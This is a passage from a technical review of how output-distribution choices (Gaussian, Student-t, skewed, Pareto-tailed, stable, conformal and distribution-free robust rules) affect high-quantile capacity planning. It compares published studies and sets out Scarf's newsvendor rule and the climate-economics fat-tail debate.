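They attribute the larger gain on the traffic data to heavier tails, but they score forecasts only up to the 90% level. The 90% quantile of a Student-t with ν = 3 is 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.28 for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The test therefore covers only levels where the Student-t forecast is normally narrower, and it cannot show how either family handles rare peaks.

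The Student-t usually gave the better centre in the satellite study's main model, the Bayesian networks and this one. A planner could therefore train with the Student-t, then re-estimate the spread and the tail from errors on data not used in training. None of the three studies tried this. It would probably have corrected most of the under-coverage in the satellite study, because a single factor accounted for nearly all of it.

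### Share returns and mixtures

In *Delphyne*, Ding, Mittal and Gopal (2025) built a foundation model for financial and general time series and tested three output distributions for it: a single Student-t, a weighted mixture of several Student-t distributions, and a mixture of a Gaussian, a Student-t, a log-normal and a negative binomial. None of the three was a Gaussian alone, so although the result may look like evidence against the Student-t, it does not show how a Student-t compares with a Gaussian.

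Ding and colleagues trained the model with each output distribution and, every 10,000 steps, adapted it to the daily returns of large US companies and measured the log score. The single Student-t did worst, and the two mixtures were about equal, so they chose the Student-t mixture because it is simpler. A mixture can combine a narrow component for calm days with a wide one for turbulent days, so its middle and tails can vary more independently than those of a single Student-t. The result suggests that one ν and one scale were too restrictive for these returns, but it gives no reason to go back to a single Gaussian.

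The benefit of the extra flexibility may be small in practice. On returns of 14 companies from 2021 to 2023, the finished model had an average log score of 1.741, compared with about 1.75 for a GARCH model with Student-t shocks, a difference of about 0.01 per day. A Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation would score 0.084 worse per period than the true distribution if returns followed a Student-t with ν = 4. A planner may therefore get much of the benefit of a more flexible shape from a single heavy-tailed family with a changing spread.

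### The comparisons side by side

Of the five studies, only the satellite study reports coverage for both a Gaussian and a Student-t. None compares the two beyond the 99% quantile, where the choice between them affects capacity most.

| Study | Data | Levels tested | Wider family | Better coverage | Beyond 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaca-Rubio and colleagues | Satellite traffic, 144 test hours | Capacity at 99%; coverage at 10%, 50% and 90% | Gaussian, in the main model | Gaussian, in the main model | No |
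| Chęć and colleagues | Electricity demand in three markets | 1% to 99% | Not reported | Not reported; scores almost equal | No |
| Hsia and colleagues | German electricity demand and power-plant output | Whole distribution, by CRPS | Gaussian, in a plotted sample of German demand | No clear difference in plots | No |
| Sprangers and colleagues | Electricity customers and road traffic | 10% to 90% | Not reported | Not reported; Student-t scored better | No |
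| Ding and colleagues | Daily share returns | Whole distribution, by log score | No Gaussian version | No Gaussian version | No Gaussian version |

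## Alternatives to a single symmetric family

The Gaussian and the Student-t are both symmetric, so they make a trough 300 units below the mean as likely as a peak 300 units above it, but demand is rarely symmetric. If all the large deviations are upward, a symmetric fit that matches their overall frequency puts half of them below the mean and so gives peaks half their true probability. For a Student-t with ν = 4, this places the far upper quantiles about 16% too close to the mean.

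### Skewed families and logarithms

A common way to skew a Student-t is to multiply the scale by a factor γ above the centre and divide it by γ below. With γ = 1.2 and ν = 4, a very large peak becomes about six times as likely as a trough of the same size. Both sides still have the same ν, so this family cannot combine a heavy upper tail with a light lower one.

Johnson's SU starts from a standard Gaussian value z and stretches it:

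x = c + λ · sinh((z + a)/b).

A positive a skews the distribution upward, and a smaller b makes the tails heavier. The tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but lighter than any power law's, so the mean and standard deviation always exist. Putting a Gaussian quantile into the formula gives the matching quantile of this distribution. The table uses a = 1 and b = 2, with c and λ set to give the running example's mean of 1,000 and standard deviation of 100. The table also includes the log-normal, which is the distribution of demand when its logarithm is Gaussian.

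| Quantile | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 | Log-normal | Johnson's SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 691 | 493 | 731 | 718 |
| 1% | 767 | 735 | 789 | 800 |
| 99% | 1,233 | 1,265 | 1,255 | 1,300 |
| 99.9% | 1,309 | 1,507 | 1,354 | 1,493 |

At the 99% level, this Johnson's SU distribution requires 35 more units than the Student-t, even though its far tail is lighter. At 99.9%, it requires 14 fewer. A planner using the 99% level may therefore gain more from getting the skewness right than from getting ν right. Johnson's SU also nearly eliminates impossible negative demand, predicting it for about one hour every 88,000 years.

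A skewed family adds a parameter whose estimate depends on a few large observations. The log-normal in the table has a skewness of 0.30, and the sample skewness of 100 Gaussian values has a standard error of about 0.24, so the two distributions are hard to distinguish using a short record. Skewness may also matter little once the centre and spread are accurate. In the electricity demand study by Chęć and colleagues, Johnson's SU scored almost the same as the Gaussian.

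A simpler alternative is to forecast the logarithm of demand and then exponentiate the quantiles. This keeps forecast demand positive and skews its distribution upward without adding a parameter. It also makes the spread grow in proportion to the level, which suits a service whose demand varies most in its busy hours.

But using a Student-t after taking logarithms is risky, because exponentiating a Student-t gives a distribution with an infinite mean for every finite ν. The mean is the integral of eˣ times the density, and the density falls only as a power of x, so the product grows without limit. Expected shortfall and the expected cost of shortages at any capacity are also infinite.

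A planner who models log demand as Gaussian with unknown mean and variance still gets a Student-t forecast for log demand, so the forecast of demand itself has an infinite mean, however long the record is. A simulation probably won't reveal this, because the average of a few thousand draws usually looks reasonable.

The quantiles remain finite but can become very large. Suppose log demand has a median of ln 1,000, a standard deviation of 0.1 and ν = 4. The 99% quantile is 1,303 units and the 99.9% quantile is 1,661. At the 99.9988% level, which gave a 90% chance of a year without a shortage, capacity is about 4,830 units, compared with 2,575 for a Student-t fitted to demand directly. Capping demand at a physical limit, such as the combined size of the customers' connections, makes the mean finite, but the mean may then depend on the cap.

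### Forecasting the quantile directly

A planner who needs only one quantile can train a model to forecast it by minimising pinball loss at the planning level, without choosing a distribution family. The forecast can reflect skew or heavy tails wherever the data have them.

This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 independent Gaussian hours, the standard error of a 99% quantile read directly from the data is about 4 units in the running example, compared with 2 for a fitted Gaussian. At 99.9%, the figures are 9 and 2. Assuming a family makes up for the limited data in the tail, but this helps only if the family is right.

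Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues compared the two approaches on real 5G traffic. The task was to decide a week ahead how many resource blocks (units of radio capacity) to give each antenna beam in each hour. They trained models on five weeks of data from 150 beams and tested them on 450 other beams in weeks 6 and 11. They penalized a missing unit nine times as heavily as an idle one, so they planned at the 90% level with the probabilistic models.

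The study included two versions of DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts one hour at a time. One predicted a Gaussian, and the other the 90% quantile directly. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) predicted the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the whole week at once. SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, and one version of an LSTM network gave only point forecasts, which served as the planned capacity.

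| Model | Cost, week 6 | Coverage, week 6 | Cost, week 11 | Coverage, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA, point forecast | 0.117 | – | 0.155 | – |
| LSTM, point forecast | 0.133 | – | 0.135 | – |
| LSTM, Gaussian | 0.081 | 93.1% | 0.139 | 91.0% |
| DeepAR, Gaussian | 0.084 | 88.8% | 0.114 | 90.6% |
| DeepAR, pinball loss | 0.082 | 90.3% | 0.121 | 82.0% |
| TFT, pinball loss | 0.075 | 82.0% | 0.116 | 71.8% |

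Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues highlight that TFT cut costs by 43.6% in week 6 compared with the LSTM point forecast. Compared with SARIMA, which cost less than the LSTM forecast, the saving was 36%. Most of that saving came from planning at the right level, since the Gaussian DeepAR, also planned at 90%, cost 28% less than SARIMA. Switching DeepAR from the Gaussian to pinball loss saved only another 2%.

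In week 11 the order reversed. The Gaussian DeepAR had the lowest cost, and the pinball version's cost was 6% higher. The pinball version's average shortage had hardly changed since week 6, but its idle capacity had grown by 75%, so its forecasts were mainly too high. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues suggest that pinball training fits the quantiles of the training period closely, while a Gaussian degrades less sharply when traffic changes. The evidence for this is thin, because the LSTM also had a Gaussian output, and in week 11 its cost was higher than that of any other probabilistic model and slightly higher than that of the LSTM's point forecast.

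The study describes its coverage figures as coverage of a 90% interval, but TFT's outer quantiles, at 10% and 90%, enclose an 80% interval. If the figures refer to that interval, TFT's coverage of 82.0% in week 6 was about right. Its coverage of 71.8% in week 11 was too low for either interval.

The study did not include a Student-t, and at the 90% level a Student-t normally gives a lower capacity than a Gaussian anyway. The study therefore supports frequent retraining more than any particular output. The main difficulty with direct quantile forecasts at high planning levels is that few observations lie beyond the quantile. Only about one hour in a thousand exceeds the 99.9% quantile, and a model that relates the quantile to weather and time of day has even fewer of those hours for each set of conditions.

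### Attaching a separate tail

Extreme value theory offers a compromise. The planner forecasts the centre with whatever method works best, chooses a high threshold u, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution only to the amounts by which outcomes exceed it. If y is the excess over u, then

P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ sets the weight of the tail. At ξ = 0 this becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail ends at y = −σ/ξ, which can represent a physical limit on demand.

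When the generalised Pareto's shape parameter ξ is positive, the probability of an excess larger than y falls as y^(−1/ξ) for large y. A Student-t tail with ν degrees of freedom falls as y^(−ν), so it has ξ = 1/ν, or 0.25 when ν = 4. A Gaussian tail approaches ξ = 0. The generalised Pareto's ξ is estimated from the peaks alone, whereas the Student-t's ν is also fitted to the thousands of ordinary hours around the centre.

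If the threshold is the quantile at level p₀, the capacity for a higher level p is

u + (σ/ξ) · [((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))^(−ξ) − 1].

Suppose the threshold is 1,200 units at the 97.5% level, and σ is 60.

| Planning level | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.25 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,255 units | 1,262 units | 1,266 units |
| 99.9% | 1,393 units | 1,497 units | 1,594 units |

The value of ξ hardly affects the required capacity at the 99% level, but it changes it by about 200 units at 99.9%, and the data may not determine ξ well. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of independent peaks above the threshold. Only 25 of 1,000 hours exceed the 97.5% level, so an estimate of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.25. A year has 219 such peaks, which would reduce the standard error to 0.08 if they were independent.

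Lowering the threshold adds peaks but also brings in ordinary hours, where the formula does not apply. The Hill estimator has the same trade-off. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) suggest using the ordinary forecast up to the highest level at which held-out data show it to be reliable, and starting the Pareto tail there.

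They forecast next-day net load, meaning electricity consumption minus the output of small local generators, in 14 regions of Great Britain. They used half-hourly data from 2014 to 2017 for development and from 2018 for testing. For the middle of the distribution, they used quantile regression, which fits each quantile by pinball loss. It was reliable up to the 97.5% level in ten regions and up to 95% in the other four. Beyond 99% it was miscalibrated in every region, despite about 70,000 half-hours of development data per region. With Pareto tails, the forecasts were consistent with calibration.

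Browell and Fasiolo tried two versions of the tail, one with fixed parameters and one in which the scale σ depended on wind, sunshine and expected net load while ξ stayed constant. They calculated the reserve that a grid operator would hold above the median forecast. The levels were realistic for electricity, where they put the ratio of reserve cost to the value of lost load at 0.01% to 0.25%. The table shows how the changing scale altered the reserve against unexpectedly high net load.

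| Planning level | Compared with a constant margin from past errors | Compared with the fixed Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | −19.8% | −0.8% |
| 99.9% | −22.1% | −3.2% |
| 99.95% | −22.9% | −5.3% |
| 99.99% | −25.8% | −10.8% |

Most of the saving comes from letting the margin vary at all, since even the fixed-tail forecast starts from quantiles that change with the weather. The changing tail is more useful for forecasts further ahead. It required more reserve than the fixed tail in 26% to 40% of half-hours, when conditions made large errors more likely. Its biggest saving over the fixed tail, 24.6%, was in reserve for unexpectedly low net load, which matters less to a planner worried about peaks.

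These results are good evidence for attaching a tail to quantile regression, but Browell and Fasiolo did not test a Gaussian or a Student-t for the whole distribution. The most extreme level, the 99.99% quantile, is also hard to check because one year contains only 17,520 half-hours, so each region should have fewer than two outcomes above it.

Neural forecasters can also have Pareto tails. *C2FAR* (Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues, 2023) divides the range of demand into bins and uses a network to predict the probability of each. The outermost bins are open-ended and contain Pareto distributions whose tail weight the network also predicts. The threshold is the edge of the last bin, so the designer still has to choose where the tail begins.

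### Mixtures and stable distributions

A mixture of distributions can separate calm hours from turbulent ones, and it can also be skewed or have several peaks. Its far tail comes from its widest or heaviest-tailed component, so a mixture of Gaussians still has a Gaussian tail, although that tail can start much further from the centre. The component that determines the tail may depend on very few observations.

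Stable distributions other than the Gaussian have much heavier tails than the Student-t distributions considered so far. The sum of independent copies of a stable variable has the same distribution as the original, apart from its centre and scale. An index α between 0 and 2 sets the tail weight, and α = 2 is the Gaussian. When α is below 2, the exceedance probability falls as x^−α for large x, as it does for a Student-t with ν = α, so the variance is infinite. When α is 1 or less, the mean does not exist either.

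Most stable distributions have no simple formula for the density, so ordinary maximum likelihood is impractical. *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a mixture of three stable distributions by matching characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by the average values of sine and cosine waves, at different frequencies, over its outcomes. The paper tests the method on hourly Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and artificial stable data. The other rows in the table are DeepAR networks with different outputs. A correct 99.5% quantile would have 0.5% of outcomes above it.

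| Output | CRPS | Outcomes above the 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.317 | 6.8% |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | 0.286 | 4.9% |
| Student-t | 0.271 | 4.6% |
| Skewed Student-t | 0.268 | 3.9% |
| Mixture of three Student-t | 0.266 | 3.5% |
| DeepLévy | 0.293 | 2.4% |

Skewness and mixing each improved the Student-t a little on both measures. DeepLévy had the fewest exceedances, but its CRPS was 8% worse than the plain Student-t's. A planner using DeepLévy would get a better forecast of the tail and a worse forecast of ordinary hours.

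Part of the remaining excess arises because Yang and colleagues calculated the quantiles from 100 possible futures drawn for each forecast. Even if a forecast is perfect, the outcome exceeds the largest of 100 draws about 1% of the time, so a model could have reached 0.5% only by making its forecasts too wide. This favours models with overly heavy tails. Yang and colleagues also chose the Bitcoin and COVID-19 test segments for their pronounced heavy tails, which creates a version of the forecaster's dilemma. On calmer data, the advantage might shrink or disappear.

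When the Bitcoin results are split into three groups by volatility, the Student-t does slightly better than DeepLévy in the calmest group. However, these results conflict with the main ones. The Gaussian's coverage at the 99.5% level is 69% to 76% in the three groups but 92.7% for Bitcoin as a whole, which no weighted average of the groups could equal.

*SHADE* (Weng and Liu, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a forecast remains. The model draws its noise from a stable distribution and stops before removing all of it, so the leftover noise widens the forecast and thickens its tails. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, stopping early raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 87.6% to between 91.0% and 91.9%. Widening the fully denoised forecast by the same amount usually gave a worse result, which suggests that the shape of the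 leftover noise helped as well as its width.

On real data, the gain depended on how heavy the tails were. The table compares SHADE's log score with that of the best competing model on each dataset. Lower scores are better.

| Data | Estimated α | SHADE | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 1.31 | 1.365 | 1.590 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 1.42 | 1.534 | 1.687 |
| Electricity use | 1.69 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
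| Road traffic | 1.84 | −0.143 | −0.141 |
| Energy futures | 2.00 | −0.967 | −1.027 |

For exchange rates and cryptocurrencies, SHADE's CRPS was 0.4% and 1.6% worse than the competitors' average, so the gain in log score probably comes from a small number of extreme outcomes. Some competitors produce only samples, so Weng and Liu had to estimate their densities by smoothing. This smoothing gives almost no density beyond the furthest sample, which may exaggerate these competitors' losses. The study reports coverage for 90% intervals but not for any extreme quantile.

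Neither model has a track record in capacity planning, and infinite variance is a poor description of demand that has a physical ceiling. Planning with such a model can also be very expensive. With α = 1.5, the 99.9% level is roughly 4.6 times as far from the centre as the 99% level. If the 99% capacity were 1,265 units, the 99.9% capacity would be about 2,230, compared with 1,507 for the Student-t with ν = 4.

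### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption about shape with a count of past errors. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. For one-sided capacity it works as follows:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the record.
2. Calculate its n errors on the rest, each equal to demand minus the forecast.
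3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank p(n + 1), rounded up, where p is the planning level.
4. Add that error to each new forecast.

With 200 held-out hours and a 99% level, the rank is 0.99 × 201 rounded up, or 199, so the margin is the second-largest error. The next outcome stays below capacity with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution, if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the held-out and new errors would not change their joint probabilities.

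The number of held-out errors, n, limits the level that can be guaranteed. A new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among them, so it exceeds them all with probability 1/(n + 1), and no finite margin can have a guaranteed level above n/(n + 1). A 99% level needs at least 99 held-out errors, a 99.9% level needs 999, and the 99.9988% level needs about 83,000, or nine and a half years of hourly data.

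Relying on 999 errors, just enough for a 99.9% margin, is also risky. The margin is then the largest error, and its guarantee holds only on average over many possible records. In 13.5% of those records, the true exceedance rate is more than twice the stated 0.1%.

Demand errors are seldom exchangeable. If the held-out hours were calm, the margin will be too small in a turbulent period, as Stocker and colleagues illustrate with share returns. Dividing each error by its forecast standard deviation before setting the margin would reduce this problem. Stocker and colleagues also simulated a sudden rise in the mean, by one standard deviation of the noise, just after the 300 held-out periods. Coverage of the standard 90% intervals fell to about 84%.

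Several adaptive methods kept coverage near 90% in that test, but they don't transfer easily to high planning levels. One of them, adaptive conformal inference, raises the target level after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. If α is the intended miss rate, the working rate α_t changes by

α_{t+1} = α_t + g · (α − miss),

where miss is 1 after an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. Stocker and colleagues tried steps of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With g = 0.005 and a 99.9% target, a single exceedance pushes the working level to 100.4%, for which no finite margin exists. The level then falls so slowly that it stays above 100% for about 800 hours. Smaller steps avoid this but take far longer to respond to a real change. Methods that rely on recent errors have a different limit, because a window of the last 50 errors cannot guarantee anything above 98%.

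### Outputs of foundation models

Some ready-made foundation models output a fixed set of quantiles instead of a distribution from a parametric family. TimesFM-3, which Google Research released in August 2026, and Toto 2.0 both give nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. Planning at the 99% quantile therefore requires an assumption about the distribution above the 90% quantile. A model trained with a Student-t output, such as Lag-Llama, can give any quantile by formula, but its extreme quantiles may still be inaccurate.

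The nine quantiles contain little information about the tail. Suppose a model forecasts a median of 1,000 units and a 90% quantile of 1,128. A Gaussian with those two quantiles puts the 99.9% quantile at 1,309, while a Student-t with ν = 4 puts it at 1,600. Yet their 80% quantiles differ by only about 5 units, well within the model's error.

Even the quantiles the model provides need checking. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 artificial series, which it could not have seen in training. The series came from nine known processes, including seasonal demand, sudden changes of level and intermittent demand. Each history had 24 to 200 observations, and the model forecast the next 12.

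On average, the 80% intervals covered 81.4% of outcomes. But coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and history length, so the average is close to 80% partly because errors cancel out. Four other foundation models averaged between 78.9% and 84.2%, which may hide similar variation. On 1,000 real monthly series, TimesFM-3's intervals covered about 76% of outcomes. In a separate simulation with longer forecasts, coverage fell from 78.8% in the first 12 steps to 76.0% in steps 25 to 48.

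The classical methods treated a sudden jump in level as extra variance, much as a Gaussian fit treats a spike, and their 80% intervals covered 97% or more of outcomes after the jump. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and covered 83% to 89%, closer to the nominal 80%. A planner whose service often moves to a new level would therefore hold much less idle capacity with TimesFM-3, at least at the 90% level. A company would first need a separate licence, because the released weights are for non-commercial use only.

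For higher levels, the planner can keep the model's median and use the distance between its quantiles as a measure of spread. The planner can then divide held-out errors by that spread and fit a Pareto tail or a Student-t to the standardised errors. This requires enough history, but a model that forecasts new series without training is most attractive when history is short.

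## Planning when the data cannot fix the tail

A 99.9% planning level may be higher than any peak on record. A year of independent daily peaks has a 69% chance of containing none above the 99.9% quantile. The planned capacity then depends mostly on which distribution family the planner assumes. The table shows how much the capacity varies with that assumption in the running example, with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 100 in every row.

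| Distribution | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1,233 units | 1,309 units |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 1,247 units | 1,371 units |
| Johnson's SU | 1,300 units | 1,493 units |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1,265 units | 1,507 units |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1,262 units | 1,590 units |
| Highest possible | 1,995 units | 4,161 units |

The last row comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which says that the quantile at level p is at most √(p/(1−p)) standard deviations above the mean. If more data cannot narrow this range, a planner can still look for a plan whose cost is tolerable across it.

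### Scarf's rule

In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf worked out how much a newsvendor should order when they know only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. For each order quantity q, he assumed the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation, then chose the q with the lowest expected cost.

The rule has a short derivation. The shortage max(D − q, 0) is half the sum of |D − q| and D − q. The average of |D − q| cannot exceed the square root of the average of (D − q)², which is √(σ² + (q−μ)²). The expected shortage is therefore at most

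½ · [√(σ² + (q−μ)²) − (q−μ)].

The expected surplus is the expected shortage plus q − μ, so the worst expected cost is c_o(q − μ) plus (c_u + c_o) times this bound. It is lowest where

(q−μ) / √(σ² + (q−μ)²) = 2η − 1,

with η the critical ratio. Solving for q gives

q = μ + (σ/2) · (2η−1) / √(η(1−η)).

| Planning level | Multiplier of σ | Scarf's capacity | Gaussian capacity | Extra cost of Scarf's plan if demand is Gaussian |
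|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.33 | 1,133 units | 1,128 units | 0.1% |
| 95% | 2.06 | 1,206 units | 1,164 units | 7% |
| 99% | 4.92 | 1,492 units | 1,233 units | 85% |
| 99.9% | 15.8 | 2,579 units | 1,309 units | 369% |

The worst-case distribution has only two values. At the 99% level, demand is 990 units in 99% of hours and 1,995 units in the other 1%.

Scarf's rule limits the expected cost but not the number of hours with a shortage. Under some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, demand exceeds 1,492 units in almost 4% of hours. A planner whose contract allows shortages in at most 1% of hours under any such distribution would have to build 1,995 units.

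### The link to the Student-t

In *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) respond to critics who object that nobody expects demand to take only two values. They argue that the order is what matters in practice, and that the order that is optimal for two-valued demand is also optimal for a more ordinary distribution.

To find that distribution, note that one more unit of capacity reduces the expected shortage by the probability that demand exceeds capacity. Applying this to Scarf's bound gives

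P(D > q) = ½ · [1 − (q−μ)/√(σ² + (q−μ)²)],

which is the exceedance probability of a Student-t with two degrees of freedom, centre μ and scale σ/√2. Because demand cannot be negative, the full result uses a censored version, in which every value below (μ² + σ²)/(2μ) becomes zero. In the running example this threshold is 505 units, and about 1% of the probability lies below it.

Scarf's rule is therefore equivalent to planning on a Student-t with ν = 2 and a scale of 70.7. The Student-t with ν = 4 and a standard deviation of 100 has the same scale, so the two plans differ only in ν. The distribution with ν = 2 has infinite variance, even though the planner started from a finite variance.

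Das and colleagues extend the result to a planner who knows the mean and the average of demand raised to some power α. At high planning levels, the robust order then behaves like the quantile of a power-law distribution with tail index α, so knowing a higher moment gives a lighter tail. For log-normal demand with a mean and standard deviation of 50, the true 99.998% quantile is 1,080 units. Scarf's rule gives about 5,640, while a planner who knows the fifth moment instead of the variance orders 1,390. But the fifth moment can hardly be estimated from a short record, because it depends on the few largest values.

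### Is the rule too cautious?

The rule is hardly cautious at moderate levels. Scarf noticed that for critical ratios between 5% and 95%, the order was very close to the one for a Gaussian approximation to Poisson demand. The objection is stronger at 99%. If each idle unit costs 1, Scarf's plan lowers the worst possible expected cost from 1,262 per hour under the Gaussian plan to 995, but raises the cost from 267 to 493 if demand is in fact Gaussian.

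Das and colleagues mixed exponential, log-normal or Pareto demand with the heavy-tailed distribution for which the robust order is optimal. They then looked for how large the heavy-tailed share had to be before the robust order became cheaper than the ordinary one. That share fell rapidly towards zero as the critical ratio approached one. The same calculation for Gaussian demand in the running example gives a similar pattern.

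| Planning level | Heavy-tailed share at which Scarf's plan becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 8% |

The test favours the robust order because it uses the contaminating distribution that suits that order best. If all demand instead followed a milder heavy-tailed distribution, a Student-t with ν = 4, Scarf's plan would cost 512 per hour at the 99% level and the Gaussian plan 377. At 99.9%, the costs would be 1,585 and 1,008. Scarf's rule is therefore worth the extra cost only if the planner suspects something close to infinite variance.

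Das and colleagues cite evidence that such demand exists, including Italian book sales with tail exponents typically below 2. But several of their examples describe how sales vary between products, such as different books. This is much more relevant to someone launching a new product than to someone running an existing service with its own record.

Assuming less about demand can mean building less capacity. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) replaces the variance with a moment of order p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. As p rises from 1, the robust order quantity starts near mean demand, increases, and then decreases. It probably starts near the mean because extra capacity does little to reduce the worst expected shortage when the tail can be extremely heavy.

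Risk aversion can also lower the order. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (Li, Mao and Valimoradi, 2025) studies sellers who know only the mean and variance of demand and want to avoid low profits. One earlier rule maximises the average profit in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, which multiplies the critical ratio η by 1 − α in Scarf's formula. With η = 99% and α = 0.5, the order drops from 1,492 units to 999, because a seller's worst profits come from low demand. Li and colleagues show that, under a broader class of risk preferences, a more risk-averse seller may order more if surplus stock costs little, but always orders less if it is expensive. A planner who fears shortages should therefore apply the risk measure to shortage costs rather than to profit.

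Other robust methods use the whole record instead of two moments. A popular version considers all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. Das and colleagues note that if demand has no upper limit, this gives the same order quantity as the record's own quantile, so it adds no protection in the tail. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) tests a newer measure of distance on a newsvendor problem with three products. The new method had the best average results on fresh data under all four kinds of demand, from truncated Gaussian to Pareto, with the clearest gains under heavier tails.

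### When the tail dominates everything

Scarf's worst case is finite because costs are linear and the standard deviation is known. With other losses, a heavy tail can make the expected loss infinite.

Economists often measure welfare by the utility function U(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ measures risk aversion. If γ is above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that expected utility may then fail to exist after small changes in the assumed distribution of consumption. Expected utility is finite if log consumption is Gaussian with a known mean and variance, but if the forecaster has to learn both from data, the forecast of log consumption is Student-t and expected utility is minus infinity. This happens for the same reason that a Student-t forecast of log demand gives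 demand an infinite mean.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built a "dismal theorem" for climate policy on this problem. It has three main premises:

- The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- People must estimate the scale of the possible harm from limited evidence, starting from a prior that rules out no scale, however large.
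- Nothing known in advance limits the total damage.

Under these premises, society should be willing to give up almost any amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. To make that amount finite, Weitzman set a floor on consumption, derived from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. By the theorem, the amount grows without limit as this payment rises and the floor falls. With γ = 2, valuing the catastrophe at 100 times present consumption puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption, where an extra unit is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. Valuing it at 1,000 times raises that multiple to about a million. Weitzman argues that any cap makes the result finite but dependent on a number nobody knows.

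William Nordhaus, another climate economist, disputes the premises in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With this utility function, society would pay even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. Real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them is extremely expensive, so the loss from a catastrophe should be very large but finite. Nordhaus also argues that ice-core data limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite result.

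Nordhaus adds that a fat tail alone is not enough for the theorem to hold. If the density of consumption near zero behaves like c^k, the expected value of an extra unit is finite as long as γ is below k + 1. To estimate k, Nordhaus fitted a power law to large falls in output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. If k = 3 is representative, the theorem would require γ of at least 4, which Nordhaus considers beyond the usual range.

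This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate was 4.2 for all disasters but about 2.3 for the largest ones, which lowers the required γ to 3.3. If the estimates describe exceedance probabilities, as Pareto exponents usually do, the required γ falls by another 1. It therefore seems better to challenge the premise about unlimited losses.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) shows what happens without that premise by comparing an exponential and a Pareto distribution for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045% under the exponential and 1.7% under the Pareto. With γ = 2 and no limit on losses, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. If that value is capped at its 5°C level, Pindyck's formulas give 10.4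 for the exponential and 7.9 for the Pareto. If it is capped at its 20°C level, they give 13.0 and 20.8. The thin-tailed forecast can therefore justify more spending than the fat-tailed one, depending on where losses level off, much as the Gaussian can require more capacity than the Student-t at moderate levels.

Willingness to pay is also limited, because different catastrophes compete for the same money. Pindyck points out that a society facing 12 possible catastrophes cannot spend 10% of its income on each.

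Weitzman (2011) answered that the basic ideas mattered far more than the particular mathematics. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can defend a particular cap.

### Caps on demand and losses

A capacity planner can often justify a cap on demand from the size of customers' connections. How much the exact cap matters depends on the cost of large shortages. Suppose log demand follows the Student-t distribution used earlier and capacity is set at the 99% quantile of demand, 1,303 units. Without a cap, the expected shortage is infinite.

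| Cap on demand | Expected shortage | Expected squared shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 units | 1.58 | about 950 |
| 50,000 units | 1.64 | about 2,600 |

If costs are linear in the shortage, even a rough cap on demand is enough, and the expected cost is infinite only because the distribution includes demands too large for any service to encounter. But if costs grow with the square of the shortage, raising the cap tenfold nearly triples the expected cost. The planner then faces a small version of Weitzman's problem and needs a well-founded cap on demand or on the loss itself, such as a maximum compensation payment.

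A cap on demand can also increase the robust capacity. If demand cannot exceed 1,800 units and the critical ratio is 99%, building all 1,800 units has the lowest worst-case cost, whereas Scarf's rule would build 1,492. Building to the cap prevents every shortage at a known cost of 800 per hour, which is less than the worst case of 995 under Scarf's rule. This holds for any cap below 1,995 units. A planner who trusts a milder distribution than the worst case would build less.

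### Stress scenarios

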